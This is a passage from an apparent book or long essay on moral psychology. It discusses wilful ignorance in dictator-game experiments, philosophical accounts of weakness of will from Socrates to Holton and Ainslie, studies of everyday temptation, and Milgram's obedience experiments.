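The weights used earlier show why this is odd. If the dictator doesn't click, the stranger can expect $3 whichever amount she takes. With a weight of *w* on his money, taking $6 is worth 6 + 3*w* to her and taking $5 is worth 5 + 3*w*, so she should take the $6 however much she cares about him. If she clicks and *w* is above one quarter, she will take $5 in one case, worth 5 + 5*w*, and $6 in the other, worth 6 + 5*w*, for an average of 5.5 + 5*w*. With a *w* of 0.5, clicking is worth 8 and not clicking 7.5. Clicking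 is better whenever *w* is above one quarter, which is also when she would choose the even split in the open version. So anyone who shares in the open version should click, but far more people shared than clicked.

Rabin had shown twelve years earlier how this could happen. In his model, one agent minds doing harm and the other only follows a rule about it. Suppose each would get 0.6 from an activity with an even chance of doing harm of size 1. For the agent who minds, going ahead blindly is worth 0.1, which is the 0.6 benefit minus an expected harm of 0.5. Finding out first is worth 0.3, because half the time she learns that the activity is harmless and goes ahead, and half the time she refrains. If the rule follower accepts any risk up to 0.6, going ahead blindly is worth the full 0.6 to her, and finding out would cut that to 0.3. Rabin compares her to a company that has a reason not to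 test its goods because the law only forbids *knowingly* selling dangerous ones.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people from many repetitions of the game. About 40 per cent of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they were given it. Vu and colleagues think the evidence is consistent with people wanting an excuse that lets them still think well of themselves.

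Results vary widely around the average. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that between 16 and 73 per cent of participants stayed ignorant across 14 of the published studies, with a median of 44 per cent. Some of this variation is easy to understand. People avoid information less when it is cheaper to get or when being fair costs less, and more when they are short of time. Other differences are puzzling. In one study, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they would see the payoffs unless they opted out. Small changes in the wording of the question can also have large effects. Because ignorance depends so much on how the choice is presented, it may not be entirely a moral weakness.

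### Other reasons not to look

Someone might leave the button alone because she isn't paying attention. She sees that $6 is more than $5 and takes it. Or she might dislike having to choose between her own interest and someone else's, and she avoids that choice by not looking, since $6 is then plainly the better option. In both cases she ends up with the selfish option without having looked for an excuse. People who stay ignorant choose what benefits themselves more often, and Vu and colleagues took this as a sign of selfishness. But as the calculation with *w* shows, even someone who cared a great deal about the stranger would take the $6 if she hadn't looked.

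*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) reports a study designed to separate these explanations, in which 878 people recruited online made several choices over ten days. In some choices they divided money between themselves and a charity, and in others between two charities, so that they had nothing to gain. Usually they had to choose between a fair division and a larger total, but in one pair of choices one option was simply better. Everyone made each choice once with all the payoffs visible and once with some of them hidden behind a button.

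| Choice | Possible reasons for not looking | Did not look | Shift in choices when people could stay ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money or a charity's | Excuse, avoiding a trade-off, inattention | 22.5% | 12.1 points towards the selfish option |
| Fairness or a larger total, between two charities | Avoiding a trade-off, inattention | 20.4% | 12.5 points towards the larger total |
| Two charities, one option better | Inattention | 13.5% | 5.7 points towards the worse option |

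People were about as likely to avoid information when their own money was not at stake. At first sight this counts against the idea that people stay wilfully ignorant to have an excuse. The difference between 22.5 and 20.4 accounts for only 9 per cent of the ignorance in the choices about people's own money.

That subtraction assumes that people had the same reasons for not looking in one kind of choice as in another. Tho Pesch and colleagues could check this because the same people made all the choices. Of the decisions not to look when the participant's own money was at stake, 41 per cent came from people who looked in both of the other cases. A third came from people who never looked, which suggests inattention, and 19 per cent from people who looked only when there was no trade-off. Many of the people behind the 41 per cent were selfish even when all the information was visible, and may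 have had no use for it. Without them, about 21 per cent of the decisions fit the pattern of someone seeking an excuse.

In choices about money for themselves and a charity, 61 per cent of people chose generously both times and 19 per cent selfishly both times. Another 17 per cent were generous when they could see all the payoffs and selfish when they could stay ignorant, while only 3 per cent did the reverse. If people had simply been inconsistent, about as many would have switched in each direction, so most of the 17 per cent were responding to the chance not to know. On questionnaires about how much they cared about others, this 17 per cent scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish. About a quarter of them had looked at the payoffs before choosing selfishly, so ignorance can't have been their excuse.

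These figures may understate excuse-seeking, because participants who dropped out were less generous and less conscientious than those who stayed, and people looked more often in later sessions. Inattention also can't explain why, as Grossman and Hua report of the older studies, people readily click the button when ignorance wouldn't give them an excuse to be selfish, although it takes the same effort. So some people do use ignorance as an excuse, but they are probably a minority of the 40 per cent who don't look. Most people in the 2026 experiment looked and then gave.

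### What the excuse is for

Some people do want an excuse, which could be evidence either for or against a preference for good. They may care about morality, since someone who didn't care about right and wrong could look at the payoffs and take the $6 without an excuse. Or they may care only about appearances. Caviola and Faulmüller defend this second view, arguing that people mainly pursue self-interest as long as they can still seem fair to others and to themselves.

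In one version of the dictator game, after a player had decided how to split $10 with a stranger, the experimenters offered the player $9 to leave. The stranger would then get nothing and never learn of the game. In two experiments, 28 and 43 per cent of players took the offer, including some who had planned to share equally. A purely selfish person would stay and keep all $10, and someone who wanted the stranger to have money would stay and share. Those who left gave up a dollar they could have kept so that the stranger would expect nothing from them. They may have wanted to avoid the stranger's bad opinion or to spare the stranger disappointment, but they evidently did not mind the stranger getting nothing.

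People also give less when others can't tell how much they kept. In a dictator game experiment by Franzen and Pointner, players used random devices that kept the experimenter from knowing what anyone had done, and they gave even less than in the usual anonymous game. In another study, proposers in an ultimatum game offered less when the other player could see only part of the money. Children did this by age eight.

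If people wanted only to look good to others, they should have no reason to stay ignorant once nobody can see what they do, because they could knowingly take the $6. Larson and Capra (2009) tested this with a double-blind version of the original experiment, in which the experimenter didn't know who had chosen what. People still chose not to know, and still behaved less fairly when they had that option. Like the students with the coin, they seem to have been hiding something from themselves.

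It is harder to tell whether people want to do right or want to think that they do. In a study that bears on this question, *Actions and the Self* (2021), Regner and Matthey asked 128 students how much money they would return to someone who had trusted them with some. In one version the money was certain to arrive. In others there was a 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance that it would not, and the student would then keep it. This risk lowers the expected cost of sending money, so a student who wants to feel generous should send more. A student looking for an excuse can tell herself that the money may not arrive anyway, and send less. Most of those who returned money when it was certain to arrive didn't change the amount when there was a risk. Among those who did, about twice as many sent less as sent more. On average, students sent back only about 25 cents less when the risk was 10 per cent and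 69 cents less when it was 50 per cent.

The preprint *Wigglers and the Willing* proposes measuring how much each person exploits such excuses by giving them three choices: one between themselves and someone else, one between two other people, and one that leaves them room for denial. Even a perfect measure would not show why people seek excuses.

An experiment could test why some people share when they can see the payoffs but stay ignorant when they can. It would use the method that showed what Suzie wanted from Frank, offering the benefit by another route. The experimenters would tell these people, unprompted, that taking $6 leaves the stranger $1, and make their choices untraceable. Anyone who took the $6 would have been sharing only because of what others thought. Before the choice, the experimenters would also give half of the group an easy way to think well of themselves, such as crediting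 them with a donation that cost them nothing. If that half shared less than the rest, they had been sharing to think well of themselves, but if they shared just as much, they minded leaving the stranger with $1. Judging by the studies of moral credit mentioned earlier, they might share less, but none of those studies tested people who look for excuses separately.

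## Whether people knowingly do what they judge to be worse

Weakness is the most charitable of the five explanations of what the shopper did, because it implies that there was nothing wrong with her values and she only failed to act on them. Philosophers call this akrasia, and apply the word only to free and intentional acts. If much wrongdoing is akratic, people prefer good to evil more reliably in their judgments than in their choices. But some philosophers have argued that akrasia never happens, and that people who seem weak have misjudged what is best, don't believe what they say, or can't help themselves.

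### Overcome by pleasure

Socrates gives the oldest argument of this kind in Plato's *Protagoras*. He imagines ordinary people saying that a man may know what is best and be able to do it, but do something else because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates argues that this explanation makes no sense, and begins by asking why people call such pleasures bad.

Socrates argues that people who disapprove of heavy drinking object to the disease and poverty that follow, not to the enjoyment, and that those are bad because they bring pain. In the same way, people call surgery and military training good, although both hurt, because they lead to health and safety. He concludes that ordinary people measure good and bad only by pleasure and pain. If so, "pleasant" and "good" name the same thing, and he can substitute one word for the other. The claim that a man does what he knows is bad because pleasure overcomes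 him then becomes that he does it because good overcomes him, which Socrates expects anyone to laugh at.

Suppose a drinker accepts 30 units of pain tomorrow in order to get 10 units of pleasure tonight. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody who could see both amounts would do this, so the drinker must have misjudged them. The pleasure is near and the pain is far off, and near things look bigger. The drinker lacks the "art of measurement" that would correct for the distance. Socrates calls his condition "ignorance in the highest degree", and adds that it isn't in human nature to go willingly after what one thinks is evil.

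The argument depends on there being a single scale of value. If only pleasure is at stake, someone who takes the smaller amount gets nothing that makes up for the loss, so it is hard to see what tempted him. But the shopper has to choose between $30 and honesty, and she can think honesty matters more while still wanting the things money would buy. Socrates also assumes that things attract us in proportion to the value we see in them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Mele denies this and holds that a reward close at hand can attract people more than they think it is worth. Like the argument in the *Meno*, this one concerns only what is good or bad for the person choosing, so the shopper could measure her own pleasures perfectly and still keep the $30.

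Plato seems to have changed his mind. In the *Republic*, a man called Leontius wants to look at the corpses of some executed people and is disgusted with himself for wanting to. He resists for a while, then runs up to the bodies and curses his eyes. Plato takes this to show that appetite can defeat other parts of the soul.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view contradicts what we plainly observe. He explains akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, by distinguishing between having knowledge and using it. A sleeping doctor knows medicine but isn't using it, and Aristotle thinks strong appetite or anger puts people in a state similar to being asleep, mad or drunk. An akratic man may give the right reasons to stop, but this doesn't show that he is using his knowledge, since a drunk can recite poetry without attending to what it means. Often he fails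 to use a particular fact. He knows that he should avoid a certain kind of food, but appetite keeps him from using the fact that the dish in front of him is of that kind.

Aristotle admits that this leaves Socrates partly right, since on this account nobody acts against knowledge they are fully using. The account would fit the shopper if the sight of the money made her forget everything else, but not if she thought clearly about the stranger's loss, concluded that she should call out, and stayed silent. Aristotle distinguishes impetuous people, who act before deliberating, from weak people, who deliberate and then don't stick to their conclusion. His comparison with drunkenness fits impetuous people much better than weak ones.

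### Hare's denial and Davidson's defence

The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached Socrates' conclusion by thinking about the word "ought". He held that moral judgments function to guide conduct by answering the question "What shall I do?", and that this takes something like a command to oneself, such as "Let me return the money", rather than a description. So when I sincerely judge that I ought to return the money, I accept that command. Accepting a command to oneself means obeying it when the time comes, if one can. On this view, anyone who keeps the money either couldn't return it or didn't really think she ought to.

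Hare explained apparent counterexamples in two ways. He thought some people, like Medea, the sorceress of Greek myth, were helpless against their passions. Others say "I know I ought to" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people would say they ought to. Both sorts of people surely exist, but J. L. Austin, a philosopher at Oxford, described a case that fits neither. His college serves an ice-cream dessert cut into one segment for each person at the table, and he takes two without losing control of himself or snatching at the dish. Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse".

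Hare thought that denying that judgments about what is best have a special tie to action would create a worse problem. Without that tie, doing what we think worst would be no stranger than thinking one stone the roundest nearby and picking up another. But we do find it strange, and people usually work out what would be best in order to decide what to do.

Donald Davidson tried to preserve both the tie and the possibility of akrasia in a paper of 1970. He set out three principles that are each plausible but seem inconsistent together:

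1. If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either.
2. If she judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.
3. People sometimes intentionally do *b* while believing that they could do *a* and judging that, all things considered, *a* would be better.

His solution depends on the words "all things considered". When we deliberate, we make judgments such as "in light of the cost, Peoria is a better holiday than Paris". These are conditional because each is relative to a consideration, here cost. A judgment that takes into account everything we think relevant is still conditional in form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Hercule Poirot thinking that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard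 did it.

The shopper may likewise judge that returning the money is better in light of everything she has considered, without ever reaching the unconditional judgment that it is better. Davidson's second principle covers only unconditional judgments, so she can keep the money without violating any of the three principles. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational because she breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires us to do what we judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to keep the money, since she could spend it, but no reason she thinks sufficient. Davidson concludes that she must find something "essentially surd", or senseless, in her own behaviour.

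Most philosophers think this account leaves out some real cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he isn't stupid and doesn't think so. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Unlike Poirot, Sam shows no sign of holding back from a conclusion. Davidson has to say that he is holding back, much as Hare has to say that he is either helpless or insincere.

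It seems better to treat Davidson's second principle as a strong tendency, with exceptions. Judgments about what is best would still usually motivate us, unlike the judgment that a stone is round. Deliberation can be useful even if its conclusions sometimes fail to move us, though it would be pointless if they never did.

### Weakness and compulsion

If Sam's judgment doesn't control his drinking, how does he differ from someone who drinks compulsively? Gary Watson, who came up with the squash player example, raised this question in 1977. Suppose the shopper judges that she should call out, but fails to resist the money. If she decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, she changed her mind about what was best. If she underestimated the effort, she made a mistake, which is a different fault from weakness. Watson thought the only remaining explanation was that she couldn't resist, which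 would make weak people as unable to resist as compulsive ones. On his view, the difference is that a person with normal self-control could have resisted the weak person's desire, and we blame weak people for not having developed that self-control.

Watson assumes that someone who could have resisted must have had some further reason for not doing so. But people often fail to use abilities they have. Austin would probably have put the second segment back if the head of the college had caught his eye, which suggests that he could have done so anyway. We could test the shopper the same way by asking whether she would have called out if a friend had been walking beside her. The test is imperfect, because an onlooker might give her strength that she lacked when alone. In an earlier paper, Watson offered another sign of compulsion. People normally act on a desire in order to satisfy it, while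 compulsive people act only to be rid of it. By that standard the shopper was not compulsive, because she was looking forward to spending the $30.

### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton thinks philosophers have been wrong to equate weakness of will with akrasia, acting against one's better judgment. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003), he imagines a man who is convinced by the arguments for giving up meat but goes on eating it. The man is weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time. If he cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent and has never intended to stop, his behaviour is odd and perhaps culpable, but we wouldn't ordinarily call it weakness. He is akratic in both cases, so akrasia can't be what makes him weak-willed. Schwitzgebel's imaginary ethicist, who condemns eating meat and then buys a cheeseburger, would be like the man in the second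 case if he had never resolved to stop.

Holton defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution, which is an intention formed to withstand desires we expect to have. Suppose that at noon I decide to work this evening, knowing that by then I will want to do something else. I may go out while still thinking that I should work, which is akrasia. But the temptation may instead corrupt my judgment, so that going out seems best. In that case I do what I think best at the time, and still show weakness of will. Holton adds "unreasonable" because some resolutions should be broken. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, should drink if the thirst becomes terrible.

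Experiments with children suggest that temptation changes how people value things. Walter Mischel and his colleagues told children that they could have one cookie whenever they rang a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see either reward were far worse at waiting than those who could see neither, although Mischel had expected that seeing the reward for waiting would help. The successful ones sang, made faces or covered their eyes, and one took a nap. Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller found that thinking about the benefits of holding out can make people more likely to give in, because those benefits seem less valuable under temptation. This happened only when the two rewards were similar in value. When the reward for waiting was much larger, thinking about it seemed to help.

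Holton concludes that we stick to resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them, though we can remind ourselves of a resolution without reopening the question. He calls the ability to do this willpower and compares it to a muscle that tires with use. That comparison is now doubtful, since psychologists have increasingly questioned the research on how self-control runs down, but his account of reconsideration doesn't depend on it.

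A shift of judgment resembles the motivated reasoning people use to persuade themselves that what they want is fair. It also makes weakness harder to recognise, because the person no longer feels any conflict. Alison McIntyre points out that if akrasia were always the worst kind of irrationality, we could escape the charge by persuading ourselves that what we are doing is best. She thinks it is usually better to give in knowingly, which she calls "a modest accomplishment".

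### Why preferences reverse

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has offered a mathematical explanation of why people change their minds as temptation approaches. Economists usually assume that people discount future rewards exponentially, which Ainslie describes in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing* as multiplying a reward's immediate value by a fixed fraction for each unit of delay. If someone who discounts in this way prefers the larger of two rewards a month ahead, she will prefer it at every later moment too, because both values change by the same proportion as time passes.

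Ainslie argues that people's discount curves are hyperbolic instead. The usual formula is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value, A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.5 per day, and a woman can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 15.

| Day | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 15 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 100 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 100 |
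| 7 | 20 | 20 | indifferent |
| 9 | 33.3 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 28.6 | 50 |

For the first week, a person may prefer to wait for the larger reward, and then her preference reverses although she has learned nothing new. Ainslie points out that a competitor could exploit her by trading with her repeatedly as her valuations changed. According to a review of his book *Breakdown of Will* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he supports the hyperbolic discount curve with studies of animals, experiments on people and clinical observations. The reviewer notes that standard theory seems to leave the will with no function, since a person whose preferences never reverse has nothing to resist.

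Ainslie also suggests that people resist temptation by making personal rules and treating each choice as a prediction of what they will do in similar cases. Suppose the same choice returns every ten days, and the woman expects to choose the same way each time. On day 8 the smaller reward is worth 25 to her and the larger one 22.2. If she also counts the next round, taking the smaller reward both times is worth 32.1 and waiting both times 32.7, so she will wait. On day 10, with the 50 in front of her, she would have to count sixteen more rounds to reach the same decision, so it helps to make the rule early. Holton doubts that such reasoning fully explains how people resist. A smoker may tell herself that if she smokes this cigarette she will never give up, but she may know that many people give up only after several failed attempts.

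Ainslie's formula describes the mistake that Socrates blamed on nearness, but it implies that measuring correctly may not cure it. The woman can calculate both values correctly on day 0, foresee the reversal, and still feel it on day 10. The formula can't settle whether she is then akratic, because it uses one quantity, V, for both how much she wants something and how good she thinks it is. She is akratic if she still thinks she should wait, but if her judgment has changed along with V, she is doing what she now thinks best.

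The model also explains less about wrongdoing than about dieting. It applies when the reward comes soon and the reasons against it come later. The shopper gets her $30 at once, and the stranger may find his pocket empty a minute later. If she cared about his loss as much as her gain, so short a delay would hardly matter. Discounting can still help explain why she neglects the guilt she will feel next week or the gradual damage to her character.

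### How often people give in

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, tried to record temptation as it happens by giving 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg, most of them students, a device that signalled seven times a day for a week. Each time, people reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, whether it conflicted with their goals, and whether they had tried to resist it or had acted on it. Participants reported 7,827 desires. About 47 per cent of these conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and people tried to resist 42 per cent.

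People acted on a desire about 70 per cent of the time when they didn't try to resist it, and 17 per cent of the time when they did. Since they tried to resist 42 per cent of desires, this suggests that they tried and failed to resist about 7 desires in 100, or nearly three per person during the moments sampled that week. Even when people rated a desire "irresistible", the top of the scale, those who tried to resist gave in only about a quarter of the time. This counts somewhat against Watson's claim that weak people can't resist. Those who gave in may have been unable to resist, but feeling that a desire is irresistible is evidently a poor guide to whether one can resist it.

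Trying to resist usually lowered the chance of acting on a desire by about 50 percentage points, but by only 11 when people were very drunk. People were also less likely to resist if someone nearby was already doing what they wanted to do.

These figures don't measure akrasia exactly. Someone who eats a chocolate mousse despite wanting to lose weight may think the pleasure is worth it, in which case she isn't acting against her judgment. Someone who thinks she should resist but doesn't try is akratic, yet the study doesn't count her among those who struggled and failed.

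Few of the conflicts were moral. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, sorted the 7,573 goals that people said their desires conflicted with. Academic achievement came up 1,489 times and using time efficiently 1,221 times, while moral integrity came up 117 times and fidelity 64, together 2.4 per cent of the total. People failed most often to resist using media such as email and social networks, giving in 42 per cent of the time, and were relatively successful at resisting sexual urges and the impulse to spend. The study probably missed some moral temptations, since its list of desires did not include wanting to lie, cheat or hurt someone. People could add other desires, but only eight of those they added were to be aggressive. They may also have been reluctant to report such desires.

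People with good self-control don't seem to be better at resisting their desires. In *Everyday Temptations*, they had weaker and less conflicted desires, but were no more successful when they tried to resist them. Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, reanalysed four similar studies with 559 people and 32,049 reports. People who scored high on self-control again reported less conflict, and they tended to indulge their desires when little was at stake. They may face fewer temptations, perhaps because they plan well. If the same is true of honesty, many honest people have seldom been tempted to steal.

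### What people call weakness

Holton originally claimed that only broken resolutions count as weakness of will in ordinary speech. He and Joshua May tested the claim in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010). They gave 97 people one of four stories and asked how far they agreed that the main character displayed weakness of will, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story, a man on a diet eats doughnuts against both his judgment and his plan. In another, a Victorian wife thinks an affair would be wrong and disastrous, but plans it and goes ahead. They then asked 274 students about a man who thinks he shouldn't go skydiving, and varied what he resolves and whether he jumps.

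| What the character acts against | Diet, affairs and football | Skydiving |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgment only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Both kinds of failure raised the ratings, but neither alone made people agree with any confidence. May and Holton concluded that most people have no strict definition of weakness of will, only a set of typical features. *Resolutions, salient reasons, and weakness of will* instead proposes a single underlying idea, that weak-willed people go against the reasons that are salient to them.

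The scores for skydiving were about a point lower throughout, which led May and Holton to suspect that people see more weakness in bad acts. In a third experiment, a student called Phil breaks a resolution to stay at home and read. Participants rated his weakness about half a point higher if he went out to get drunk and pick fights with immigrants than if he went out for pizza and a film. The difference was only just statistically significant, but later studies found a much larger one.

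Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, used a pair of stories about a professional assassin called John. In one, John concludes that he should quit, but the money sways him and he kills again. In the other, he concludes that he should go on killing, but a feeling that it is wrong sways him and he looks for other work. In both, he acts against his judgment and his decision. Across these stories and a similar pair about a robber, people's agreement that the character showed weakness averaged 5.73 on a nine-point scale when he did wrong and 2.74 when he did right.

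Newman and colleagues think this is because people assume that everyone has a good "true self", which John seems to betray when he kills and follow when he quits. Participants' answers about whether John had gone against his true self accounted for part of the difference in their ratings. They were also more likely to say that he had gone against his own decision when he did wrong, although he had gone against it in every version.

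People's judgments about someone's true self seem to reflect their own values. An earlier study by the same group described one man who believed that homosexuality was acceptable but felt disgust at it, and another who believed that it was wrong but desired men. Liberals tended to count the first man's belief as part of his true self but not the second man's, and conservatives did the opposite. The belief that people are good at heart is widespread, but these studies give no evidence that it is true. They do give us a reason to be careful when someone blames a wrong on weakness. If we call the shopper weak, we may be charitably assuming that deep down she preferred to return the money, which is what we were trying to find out.

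### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. The people around Huck have taught him that this is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. He decides that he ought to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't bring himself to do it. He thinks he is weak and wicked, but most readers think he does the right thing.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the case in 1974 to show that sympathy can be a better guide than a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly goes further and argues that Huck deserves credit. On her reading, his time with Jim has made him see Jim as a person like himself, and this perception motivates him even though he never states it as a principle. Arpaly also describes Emily, a chemistry student who has always judged that she should finish her doctorate. Emily grows restless and sad, discounts those feelings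 whenever she reconsiders, and one day quits on impulse. If she has no talent for chemistry and little in common with those who thrive at it, her feelings were a response to good reasons that she had left out of her deliberations. Arpaly concludes that an agent's best judgment "is just another belief."

A defender of Davidson can reply that Huck and Emily still reason badly, since neither thinks that the reasons favour what they do. That is true, but Huck still does the right thing. Akrasia is therefore no more a tendency to do wrong than to do right, and whether it makes people better or worse depends on how good their judgment is. A society that shared the judgments of Huck's neighbours and taught everyone always to follow them would have fewer broken diets, but it would also return more people to slavery.

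### How much wrongdoing weakness explains

Cases like Sam's make it likely that people sometimes do what they judge to be worse, so Socrates was probably wrong to think it impossible. But a wrong is akratic only if the person thinks at the time that it is worse overall, and many of the people described so far didn't think so. Some wanted the money more than they wanted to be fair, and others had avoided the facts or changed their idea of fairness to suit themselves. Even the ethicists who ate the meat they condemned may have thought eating it was worthwhile overall.

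Weakness of will is most plausible as an explanation of small failures that people regret and repeat, such as losing their tempers or putting off a call to a lonely parent. It does not explain well the wrongs that take months of planning. Someone who embezzles from her employer every week for a year has many calm moments to stop, so she has either found a way to justify the theft or decided that the money matters more to her than doing right.

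We can often tell whether someone is weak or ranks the good lower from what they do before the temptation arises. A weak person who foresees temptation should welcome an easy way to bind herself to her better judgment, as the woman in Ainslie's example would on any of the first seven days. But the dictators who gave up a dollar to leave the game were avoiding the chance to share, as a dieter avoids a bakery. This suggests that sharing was the temptation and keeping the money was their considered choice.

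An experimenter could offer people the reverse arrangement by asking them a week in advance whether they wanted to commit to an equal split. If many people who would otherwise keep everything on the day accepted, weakness would explain much of their selfishness. The shopper had no warning, so we would have to look at what she did afterwards. If a friend recognised the stranger from her description and offered to pass the $30 on, she would probably be relieved to hand it over if she had kept it out of weakness.

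## Why ordinary people take part in cruelty

A mass killing may last for years and needs thousands of participants, most of whom have many calm moments in which they could stop. Weakness of will is therefore unlikely to explain much of it. Some participants may not care what happens to the victims as long as the pay is good. Others may follow orders they dislike, believe that the killing is right, or want the victims to suffer. People with any of these motives can kill in the same way, so historians and psychologists have to look at what else they do to tell the motives apart.

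### Milgram's experiment

The psychologist Stanley Milgram wanted to know how far people would go in hurting someone because an authority told them to. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes how forty men aged between 20 and 50, among them postal clerks, teachers and labourers, came to Yale University for what they thought was a study of memory. Each received $4.50 to keep whatever happened. Each volunteer met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

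The teacher sat at a panel of 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and "XXX". He tested the learner on pairs of words, and for each wrong answer he had to give a shock one switch higher than the last. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and after 315 volts he made no sound. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session only if all four failed.

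Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that about one person in a hundred would continue to the strongest shock. Of the 40 men who took part, 26 did, and none stopped before 300 volts.

Few of Milgram's participants seemed indifferent. Many sweated, trembled, groaned or dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and the men took pains afterwards to say they were not sadists. One businessman pushed his fist into his forehead, muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", and obeyed to the end. Milgram thought many of them were acting against their own values. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience in the strict sense as feeling that a demand is immoral and complying anyway.

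That sounds like akrasia, except that hurting the learner did not tempt them. Refusing would have meant an awkward scene with an experimenter who could not punish them or take back the money. If the wish to avoid that scene was enough to keep them going, they cared about the learner's pain, but less than about their own embarrassment.

### Distance, company and orders

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment with 780 people. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combines the results. His 1963 paper describes only the first version.

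| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Teacher reads out the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall (the 1963 paper) | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
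| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

In the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, 43.6 per cent of people went that far, so most refused at some point. Small differences in obedience between versions may not be meaningful. When Milgram ran one version twice with different actors, 26 of 40 people obeyed with the first pair and 20 of 40 with the second.

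When the teachers in Milgram's experiments could choose the shock level themselves, only one in forty gave the highest shock, so hardly any of them can have been looking for a chance to torture somebody. They also found it harder to go on when they could see or touch the learner, just as King Xuan spared the ox he had seen and sacrificed a sheep he had not. According to Milgram's book *Obedience to Authority* (1974), when the experimenter was out of the room, some teachers gave low shocks and told him over the telephone that they were raising them. These teachers were willing to protect the learner as long as they did not have to defy the experimenter in person.

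The version with 37 obedient teachers is the most troubling because it most closely resembles how a large organisation kills. Most people in such an organisation write lists, drive trains or guard gates, and never touch a victim.

Jerry Burger (2009) repeated part of Milgram's experiment in the United States. He stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out, because 79 per cent of the people who passed that point in Milgram's experiments went on to the end. Twenty-eight of Burger's 40 participants were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's matching version, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Burger had excluded volunteers whom the experience might harm, and he could only infer what his participants would have done at 450 volts. In Poland, 36 of 40 people in the usual set-up went as far as 150 volts (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025, *Becoming a teacher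 can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*).

### Did they believe in the shocks?

Milgram wrote in 1963 that, with few exceptions, the men were convinced they were giving painful shocks. His 1974 book reports more doubt among participants, based on questionnaires he sent out after the experiments. Of those who replied, 56 per cent had fully believed in the shocks, and another 24 per cent had had doubts but thought the learner was probably getting them. The rest were unsure or thought he was not.

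Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared these answers with what each person had done, but Milgram did not publish the analysis. Gina Perry, an Australian historian of science, found it in the archives. She and three colleagues reported in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* that in 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed the shocks were real stopped at a lower shock level, on average, than the rest. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. Perry concludes that empathy and defiance were the dominant reactions.

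The figures in Milgram's book suggest a smaller difference. Of those who obeyed, 48 per cent said they had fully believed in the shocks, compared with 62.5 per cent of those who refused. So about 38 per cent of the full believers went to the last switch, at 450 volts, compared with about 52 per cent of everyone else. (Dolan's multiple is probably an odds ratio, and it depends on where one draws the line between believers and doubters.) Disbelief therefore explains some of the obedience, but not all of it.

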